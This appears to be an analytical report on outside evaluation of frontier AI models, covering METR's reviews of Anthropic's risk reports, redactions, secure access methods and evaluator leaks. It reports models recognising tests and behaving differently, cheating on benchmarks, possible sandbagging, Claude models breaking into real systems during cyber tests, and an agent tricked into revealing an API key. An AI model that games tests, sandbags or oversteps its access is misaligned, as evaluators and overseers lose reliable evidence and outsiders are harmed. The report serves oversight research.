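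Internal access has shown that models may recognise tests without saying so. Heidari and colleagues looked for a signal in the internal activity of six open-weight models that would separate test questions from ordinary users' messages. In every model they found one that scored above 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when they gave the models an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model recognised it as a test. The internal signal also poorly predicted which answers would mention the test.

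The signal may partly reflect the style of the questions, since a mathematics problem doesn't look much like a casual chat. But it also seems related to testing, because the models mentioned tests more often when Heidari and colleagues strengthened the signal.

Anthropic has developed a method that translates Claude's internal activity into readable text. In one test, Claude could have blackmailed someone but didn't. It never said that it suspected a test, but the translated text included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Noqta reports that, in the same work, the method found unspoken awareness of being tested in about 26% of coding-benchmark problems and in under 1% of real conversations.

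*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* notes that the translations can contain false claims and depend on which part of the model someone reads, so an evaluator needs other evidence before relying on them. In a test reported by Noqta, AI auditors looking for a model's hidden motives succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts with the method, though that was up from under 3% without it.

It is much less clear how far awareness of being tested changes a model's results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared the behaviour of six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Scores moved substantially in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or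 wrong.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, got a different result from a quick experiment. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on one task, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark. The figures for the previous version, Fable 5.1, were 57% and 53%. Cheating can raise a capability score, so one sentence in a prompt could change the score of one model and hardly affect the next.

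Anthropic has reported how often its newest models show evaluation awareness, but not how much it affects them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which internal evidence linked awareness to something the model did in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The card gives little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. These studies concern safety behaviour and cheating, so they don't show how much awareness raises or lowers capability scores. Evaluators with internal access can therefore find out that a result is suspect, but they can't yet correct it.

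### An experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would use one unaltered frontier model. The organisers would randomly assign teams of similarly skilled evaluators to different levels of access, with the same deadline and computing budget. Each team would estimate the model's success rate on the same private tasks without seeing the other teams' work. Some teams would get only black-box access, some could also fine-tune the model, and some could study its internals as well. Others would get black-box access plus the developer's scaffold and internal test results, to separate the value of information from the value of deeper access to the model.

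Nobody knows the true limit of a frontier model, but the organisers could compare each estimate with the best honest performance anyone achieved, including the developer's staff. If one team concluded that the model succeeds at most 5% of the time and another reached 40% on the same tasks, the first team's result was a false negative.

The experiment would need several teams at each level, because some teams are better than others. With three teams at each of two levels, the three with deeper access would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the three best estimates even if access made no difference. With five at each level, the chance of the five with deeper access producing the five best estimates falls to 1 in 252.

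It would be cheaper for a single team to record its estimate with black-box access, and again each time it gets more access. Taylor and colleagues did roughly this with their artificial models. Some of the improvement would come from practice, but the record would still show which additions changed the team's estimate. METR's team at Anthropic could try this with the next Claude model. If its estimate hardly changed after the black-box stage, Anthropic would have a good reason to offer less access for routine capability tests.

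## Can readers rely on what developers state and redact?

Developers publish only summaries of much of the information that would improve a capability estimate, such as their internal test results. Readers can't check a summary against records they haven't seen, but an evaluator who has read both can tell them how well the two match. METR has done this several times since October 2025 with Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company sets out how much risk it believes its models pose and why. The reports cover more than capabilities, but much of their argument depends on what the models can do, because a model that can't manage long or complex tasks can't do much damage on its own.

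### The pilot of October 2025

The pilot report covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered this risk very low but not negligible. One of its main reasons was that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work.

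According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read Anthropic's report with and without redactions. It also read a draft critique by a team inside Anthropic, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. Anthropic completed a checklist of assurances like the one OpenAI had answered for GPT-5. METR then asked for more detail on several points, including whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

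The public saw most of the report. Anthropic removed some technical details about how it filtered training data, how it trained its models, how they differed between generations, and how its internal research was going. It marked each gap where it occurred, and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions under four headings:

- **Scope:** what kind of information was missing, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons, which were to prevent misuse and protect commercial secrets.
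- **Balance:** whether the redactions weighed the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in knowing.
- **Materiality:** whether anything missing affected METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions justified, and only a few affected its assessment. Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 using an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", which measures how much computing a model's performance would have required if algorithms had stayed the same. The estimate and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 stayed private, but at METR's suggestion, the final public version stated that METR had received them. This private evidence raised METR's confidence, and METR relied on it when it agreed that the report's conclusion also applied to Opus 4.1.

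METR's criticisms were mostly about reasoning that anyone could examine. It thought Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with a very expensive scaffold, such as one that tried each task 1,000 times and took a vote on the answer. Anthropic had published no results for such scaffolds. Anthropic had also argued that its efforts to make Opus 4 reliable would make sandbagging difficult, but it didn't describe those efforts. METR pointed out that if they had concentrated on short tasks, the model could still sandbag on long ones.

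An earlier draft of the review raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version raised 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems before publication. The fixes improved the published report, but the public saw fewer of Anthropic's original mistakes.

### Two reviews in the spring of 2026

For its next two reviews, METR instead published separate reviews of the original and revised texts, and told readers to rely on its review of the original.

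In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, another internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis. Its main concern was that Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected that there was more.

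METR wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. An evaluator can't have this evidence when a company is deciding whether to release a model.

The May 2026 review was harsher. It covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because no one had publicly reported that the model had automated research in an important field.

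Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". If 15 of 16 people answered such a survey and all said no, a summary reporting 16 negative answers would hide the possibility that the last person disagreed. One answer hardly changes the average, but it matters more if the claim is that nobody thought the model could do the job. Someone who read only a summary of the survey would have had little chance of finding the mistake.

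This report had no marked redactions for METR to assess. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of research skill, internal monitoring for signs of faster progress, and the survey. METR had seen some of this evidence in other projects, but it did not review whether Anthropic should have left the evidence out. A report with no redactions can therefore omit more than one with several. Readers could see where something was missing from the 2025 report, but in the February report they saw only Anthropic's summary.

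### The August 2026 report

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomed the next report, which was 186 pages long. He thought Anthropic had revealed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming, but his favourable view assumed that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". METR could judge that assumption better because it had the private version.

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from that private version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall risk from misalignment, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. This time the hidden evidence lowered their confidence, because examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than readers would have supposed.

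In November METR reviewed the section on automated research, with far more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But the private evidence made Anthropic's early-warning threshold look closer, and METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed it already. METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

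### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's complaint about understatement is easiest to check against one sentence in the public report, where Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported to investors that Anthropic believed the work was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

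*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and thought this was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

The public statement and METR's figure can both be accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the statement would also be accurate if the speed-up were 1.2, which would put the company in a very different position. The table shows how long it would take at each speed-up to do what used to be a year's work.

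| Speed-up | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 8 months |
| 1.97 | 6 months and about 3 days |
| 2 | 6 months |

A reader who knew only that the speed-up was significant but below 2 might reasonably have guessed 1.5 and been wrong by nearly two months, whereas the difference between 1.97 and 2 is three days. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

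The public wording is also more certain, because it places the speed-up below 2, while the private wording to METR allowed that it might be on either side. Suppose the estimate of 1.97 had a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.44 and errors followed a bell curve. The chance that the true speed-up was above 2 would then be about 45%. Anthropic's suspicion that its estimate was too high would lower that chance, but probably not enough to make "not yet" a safe statement.

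This does not show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. The company reported its best guess, METR's 1.97 comes from a single indicator, and Anthropic let METR see the private version and write about the difference. But the public wording left out the part that would have worried readers, even though the quantity it described bears on one of Anthropic's own warning thresholds. A fact-check of the public report would not have caught the omission, because the sentence was literally accurate.

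### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

In its November assessment, METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of the change was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

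*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling its access to Anthropic's internal data "unprecedented". Anthropic also supplied measurements from different stages of training, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model, but it could refuse individual requests. According to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. METR's conclusions about them therefore rely on Anthropic's test results, not on METR's own capability evaluation.

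Most of the METR staff involved concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team also said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have been surprising.

The main published evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI. The estimate depends heavily on the method:

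| Method | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways to analyse the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the tasks are. Brinsa notes that METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR's possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 were that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

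Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. As Mowshowitz points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old pace. The unreleased models made that explanation less plausible. METR could place them on the same timeline as the public models because it knew when most Anthropic employees got access to each one.

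METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of it by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If the rate of model improvement doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its earlier level. On METR's best guess, AI's contribution might therefore still have been below a factor of 2 in October, although the rate of model improvement may not match the speed of research.

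Employees polled informally on Slack said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of a week may still have to wait for the training run, and the experiment may lead nowhere.

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the main finding significant despite the range of estimates, but notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. It's uncertain how far the gains extend to messier work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

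### The evidence METR could not describe

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the main subjects METR could not discuss. Each appears below beside the most closely related conclusion that METR could publish.

| What METR could publish | What it saw but could not describe |
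|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast, with the index results behind that estimate | Key intermediate measures |
| AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and faster compute growth does not explain it | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Nothing METR found would clearly prevent further acceleration | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

Readers can repeat parts of the index analysis with different assumptions, but they can do much less to test the conclusion about bottlenecks, which may matter most for what happens next. Outside economists cannot see Anthropic's records. If those records showed that a shortage of some resource would start to have an effect within six months, an economist who could read them might draw a different conclusion from METR's.

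METR's staff based their judgment of "about twice" on the hidden evidence as well as the benchmarks. Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore lose more from the redactions than they would if the evidence had only one reasonable interpretation. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", which is the situation Cotra wanted evaluators to avoid.

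Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR reports that Anthropic made the redactions because the missing details could help other developers move faster.

Anthropic's reason is plausible for at least some of the material. An estimate of how much progress came from better algorithms could show rivals where to put their effort, and Dario Amodei had called in September for the whole industry to slow down. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial position, and Chan and Huamani reported that the company was about to sell shares to the public. Readers can't tell how many of the redactions served each purpose. METR gave its opinion that the redactions in the 2025 pilot struck a reasonable balance, but in November it reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. A new assessment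 under the same four headings would have given readers more information without revealing any secrets.

Anthropic also affected what evidence existed by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. It did so partway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion. Because the work was never finished, there was nothing to redact, and readers know about the check only because METR disclosed it. METR also disclosed that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

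### Terms that allow a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but on weaker disclosure terms. METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could use in the public report. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements, in which it had needed approval for certain reports.

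However, a company could leave unannounced at any time before it approved the use of its information. This option can distort the record even if no company uses it. If five companies had joined and the one with the worst results had left, readers would have seen an accurate report on four companies and might have assumed it represented the industry.

The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted this only when it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It challenged relatively few redactions because it wanted to stay on good terms with the companies. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor especially relevant.

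METR was open about all these compromises, which makes the report easier to interpret. If the report contains no criticism of a company on some point, METR may have found nothing wrong, or it may have left out a problem it couldn't prove.

### How to describe what is missing

METR's terms in the autumn of 2026 gave readers more to rely on. For the two November publications, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also promised that it had described every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

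METR's practices suggest that a useful notice should include marks where the developer removed text, a list of withheld subjects, and a statement of whether the missing evidence mattered to the evaluator. The list helps because marks don't reveal evidence that the developer never included, such as the unpublished survey data behind the February report.

It would also help readers if evaluators said whether redacted evidence raised or lowered their estimates. For example, if an evaluator said that redacted forecasts made it expect faster progress, readers would know how to adjust their own estimates. Evaluators can often disclose this safely, but not always. If METR revealed that a forecast had raised its estimate from 1.5 to 2, the developer's rivals would learn a good deal about the forecast. METR found that it could not describe some redactions clearly without disclosing the information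 Anthropic had asked it to protect.

### What a second evaluator could show

This record comes mostly from one evaluator and one unusually open company, so it cannot show what less open developers withhold. Anthropic chose to let METR compare its public and private reports, and a company with an embarrassing gap between the two would have had good reason to refuse. METR also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the overall risk in every review, even when it found the evidence inadequate. That could mean that Anthropic's conclusions were sound or that METR is slow to disagree with them, and readers can't tell which from METR's own reviews.

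A second evaluator could check METR's estimate of the speed-up by reading the same unredacted August report and the same data. It should record one estimate based on the public report alone and another after reading the private material, without discussing either with METR. If its estimate rose from 1.5 to 2, the public report's wording would probably be the problem. If it stayed near 1.5 while METR's was 2, readers would know that the hidden evidence supports more than one view and that METR's estimate depended heavily on its own judgment.

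Anthropic could choose a reviewer from the other evaluators it already works with or has approached, such as SecureBio and Hugging Face. The reviewer would need people who understand how companies train advanced models, and should have no financial interest in the answer. Another option, which Mowshowitz supports, is for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report itself.

Two evaluators who read the same file would both miss whatever it omits. To find out whether Anthropic left anything important out of the private version, at least one of them would have to search the underlying records and choose which employees to interview. Repeating the exercise at OpenAI, Google and Meta, with no company able to withdraw silently, would show whether Anthropic's public reports match its private ones more or less closely than its rivals' public reports match theirs.

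## Can sensitive information be shared without doing harm?

Anthropic let METR read evidence that METR could not publish because rivals might have used it. Developers withhold other facts from evaluators entirely. Whether developers need to withhold a fact depends on what harm it could do and whether an evaluator can use it without being able to pass it on.

### How disclosure could do harm

Developers and their critics often discuss "sensitive information" as if it were all one thing, but it covers at least five separate dangers:

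- **Theft of the model.** Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it for good, strip out its safeguards and avoid the cost of training it. An evaluator who holds a copy, or a password to a server that does, is one more target for thieves.
- **Loss of trade secrets.** An evaluator who learns how a developer trains its models could tell a competitor, or go to work for one.
- **Help to attackers.** A description of a model's filters helps people get round them. A stolen password to a helpful-only version is worse, because that version has no refusals to get round.
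- **Leaks of customer data.** Records of real use can include medical questions, names and companies' private code.
- **Spoiled tests.** Once test questions reach a developer's servers, they can end up in the next model's training data.

*Position* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that suddenly learned two years' worth of improvements could get the same result with an eighth of the computing power. The estimate also implies that secrets lose value quickly, so a detail too valuable to publish today may be fairly harmless in two years.

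Secrecy sometimes protects only the developer. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a company may hide its training data to make a copyright claim harder to prove. It may also be vague about model versions so it can test a cautious one and sell a more useful one. An evaluator who is refused information should therefore ask what harm the developer wants to avoid.

### What evaluators need to hide

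Evaluators also have secrets to protect, including their test questions and scoring methods. A developer that knows exactly how the evaluator will score answers can train for a high score even without seeing the questions. Some questions, such as those that government experts write about cyberattacks, are dangerous in themselves.

A privacy problem arises when either the developer or the evaluator needs information that the other wants to hide. When this happens in both directions, Bucknall and colleagues call it the mutual privacy problem. For example, an evaluator may need a helpful-only model that the developer would rather not share, while the developer wants to check the grading by seeing the questions its model failed, which the evaluator would rather keep private.

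Most arrangements protect the developer much better than the evaluator. In late 2024 the organisers of the ARC-AGI benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions. They held back their fully private set because the test ran through OpenAI's interface, where the company could have recorded the questions.

An evaluator's requests also reveal what it suspects. If it sends 500 questions about one pathogen, the developer could train the model to refuse questions about that pathogen before the evaluator's next test. The model would then look safer than it is, because the training would not have covered other pathogens.

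### Sharing access without handing over a copy

Several methods let one party use information that the other keeps. They differ most in how much they protect the evaluator.

| Method | What the evaluator sees | What the developer sees | What the method can't protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Structured access through an interface** | Outputs, and any internal values the developer allows | Every request, unless it keeps no record | Details that someone can work out from the outputs |
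| **On-site reading room** | Documents, logs and code on a company device | Potentially everything the evaluator opens or types | What the reader remembers |
| **Secure enclave** | Only the results both sides agreed on | Only the results both sides agreed on | Secrets that leak through flaws in the chip |
| **Zero-knowledge proof** | An answer, and proof of which model gave it | The question | The evaluator's questions |

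With **structured access**, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. The evaluator sends a prompt, some training data or a small program, and the server applies it to the model and returns the result. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, use the term "de facto white-box" for an interface that lets evaluators run any process on a model without copying it. Taken literally, "any process" would include a program that prints the weights, so the developer has to limit what the server returns. Companies already sell ordinary versions of this access, including fine-tuning, so it is cheap and mature. However, evaluators can't easily check from outside whether the developer is keeping a promise not to log their requests.

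Outputs can also reveal facts about the model. To choose the next token, a language model turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the list has 4,000 numbers, the scores can vary in only 4,000 independent ways, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Someone who collects slightly more than 4,000 full sets of scores can find the length of the list, called the model's width, and then work out much of the model's final layer. Carlini and colleagues did this to commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), recovering the final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20.

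That leak is real but small, since the final layer is a tiny part of a large model. A developer can reduce it by rounding the probabilities, showing only the highest few or limiting the number of requests. Evaluators would lose fairly little from these limits, because in the experiments on suppressed knowledge, most of the benefit of deeper access came from fine-tuning, which doesn't require full probabilities.

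In an on-site reading room, the evaluator works at the company on its devices and leaves without files. For its pilot with OpenAI, Transluce will use OpenAI's devices and infrastructure, and OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security and confidentiality problems. Transluce can also run some of its own tests, but it has to bring them onto OpenAI's equipment. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell described on-site evaluation as the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". By November 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to it, so the obstacle was probably companies' unwillingness more than technology.

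A locked room requires staff time, desks and supervision, and it doesn't scale to hundreds of researchers. It also can't stop someone from remembering that a rival abandoned a certain training method. Companies can use contracts and waiting periods to discourage people from using what they remember, but they can't prevent it. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments, for example, include "cool off periods."

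**Secure enclaves.** An enclave is a protected area of a chip whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A test in one would go as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that runs the test and on what it may report.
2. The chip loads the program and issues a signed fingerprint of it, so both sides can check that nobody has changed it.
3. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form, and the evaluator does the same with the questions. Each releases its key only if the fingerprint is right.
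4. The program runs the test, reports the agreed results and erases the rest.

This is the only method in the table that hides the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. Cloud companies already rent out chips with this feature, but a leading model needs many such chips working together, and engineers have to adapt the developer's software to them. The chips also have flaws, and in 2025 an attack called TEE.fail used cheap equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secrets from enclaves. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the developer has if the test runs in its own data centre. An evaluator worried about exposing its questions would do better to use a third party's data centre.

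Having to agree in advance which results will be released is also a drawback. METR discovered GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating by reading what the model did, which would have been impossible with a program that reported only a score. The two sides would have to agree to let the evaluator, but not the developer, take away the transcripts.

**Zero-knowledge proofs** let someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights, a short code that would change if the weights did. When the evaluator sends a question, the developer returns the answer with a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced it. The evaluator can check the proof without seeing the weights.

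The proofs are slow to produce. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 1,000 proofs would take more than ten days on the same hardware, and the most capable models are far larger. The method also protects only the developer and not the evaluator, whose questions the developer still sees.

### Proving which model gave the answer

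Evaluators often need to know only whether the model they tested is the one the public gets. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number that reveals nothing about how the model works. These numbers take almost no effort to assign and would have exposed the switch between the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick, if Meta had used them honestly.

A fingerprint of the weights is harder to fake, but someone has to confirm that the fingerprinted model produced the answers. A trusted third party with access to the weights could rerun the model on a random sample of the questions and compare the answers. If the developer had used another model for 5% of the answers, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The third party has to allow for small differences, since the same model can give slightly different numbers on different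 chips. This takes much less computation than proving every answer, but the third party sees the questions and uses the weights, so both the evaluator and the developer have to trust it.

Neither method shows that the model did its best, or that the filters and scaffold around it were the same.

### What has gone wrong so far

The best evidence about leaks from evaluators comes from METR's August account of two attacks on its own systems (METR, 2026). In March, a METR researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents through an app on a personal cloud server. A fault in the app's AI-written code silently turned off the login check. An attacker found the app, prompted an agent to reveal its API key, and used the key to spend about $600,000 worth of credits for public models over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use huge numbers of tokens and the credits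 were free, with no spending limit.

In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left a way into a database of unpublished results, which mistakenly included some output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found the flaw and told METR. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or read any private data.

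METR sorts its data by sensitivity, and the results differed by type:

| Type of data | What happened |
|---|---|
| Keys and results for public models | Attackers stole one key |
| Output from private models, or with hidden reasoning | METR accidentally exposed some, apparently without anyone taking it |
| Architecture, training methods, release dates, internal incidents | METR knows of no unauthorised access |

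METR investigated itself, with help from a security firm it hired, and finding no evidence of theft doesn't prove that nothing was stolen. Two incidents at one organisation are also too few to estimate a leak rate. But METR called them near misses, hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones. METR could not have exposed a file it didn't hold, so the May mistake also supports keeping sensitive transcripts on the developer's servers.

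Testing has also done more visible harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during an evaluation involving an outside company's test environment, then broke into a real organisation's systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards, and a misconfiguration had given them internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the institute had intentionally given it access.

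OpenAI described a similar accident in an outside test. The testers had told the models to attack a fictional target and said that there was no internet access. But the models did have internet access, and the target's name happened to match a real domain, so a model broke into a real website.

The harm in these cases came from running models without safeguards in environments that were not sealed off, rather than from leaked secrets. A developer's own staff can make the same mistake. Evaluators still need models with the safeguards off, but someone should first check that the test environment is sealed off.

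### What other industries share

Outsiders inspect commercial secrets in many industries besides finance. Tlaie and Farrell give two European examples. The Digital Services Act requires audits of very large online platforms, in which auditors have access to source code and all relevant data. Outside reviewers of high-risk medical devices often examine the devices' algorithms, training data and validation methods.

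These precedents show that companies can operate under outside inspection, but they don't show how often inspectors leak information. A leak could also do more harm in AI. Leaked accounts can damage a company, but a leaked model without safeguards could also help someone attack a hospital.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a closer parallel. A country facing a surprise inspection may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, but if it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. A similar rule for AI would let a developer withhold its training code, for instance, but require it to offer a controlled search or a sworn answer instead.

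### The OpenAI researchers dismissed in October

Evaluators also learn a great deal from conversation, which no enclave can control. According to two of the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, the dismissals were about who may share what information with outsiders.

The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story on 1 October, reporting that three safety researchers fired by OpenAI had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (summarised in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). In a broader statement that day, OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and alleged a pattern of misconduct (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

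A week later the three replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on X. Each described a different reason:

| | What they say OpenAI told them | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Tomek Korbak**, technical contact for METR | He was fired for how he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
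| **Mikita Balesni**, who also worked on the Hugging Face investigation | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| **Jasmine Wang**, a programme manager | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, she asked IT to remove it, and she reported an accidental click within minutes |

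Korbak says OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. All three deny leaking information to *The Information* for an article about OpenAI's Astra model.

OpenAI disputes their account. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company said it had found several clear violations, and it did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it said that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal OpenAI memo read, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". METR declined to comment.

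The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI hasn't published which information the three mishandled or which rules they broke, and the three can't prove that they shared nothing improper. Wang says her case had nothing to do with METR. Korbak's case is the hardest to judge because, according to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation. He and his managers could have honestly disagreed about whether he was within the rules.

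The three feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR or to give outsiders much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR and signed a new agreement with it in November. The access was narrower than Sam Altman had promised, but nobody has shown that the firings were the reason. The letter also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. The November protocols contain rules on conversations with these groups, though critics find them too restrictive.

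A developer could avoid much of this by writing the rules before the evaluators arrive. It could make a short list of subjects that any employee may discuss and name a person who can quickly approve the rest. An employee who kept to the list would have a defence. In the October dispute, the Safety and Security Committee could compare the messages sent to METR with the policies in force on the day each was sent, and publish its conclusion without the messages.

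### What developers can share now

Most of what evaluators need for a capability estimate carries little risk if the developer matches the method to the danger.

| Information | How to share it now | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, safeguards, number of attempts, time allowed | Publish it | Very little |
| Internal test results and chain of thought | Let evaluators read them on the developer's systems | Transcripts may contain customer data |
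| Helpful-only version and fine-tuning | Provide an interface, short-lived passwords and a sealed test environment | A stolen password, or a model that gets out |
| Known weaknesses in safeguards | Share privately, and publish after repair | An early leak would help attackers |
| Training methods and architecture | Show only the relevant parts, on site | What the reader remembers |
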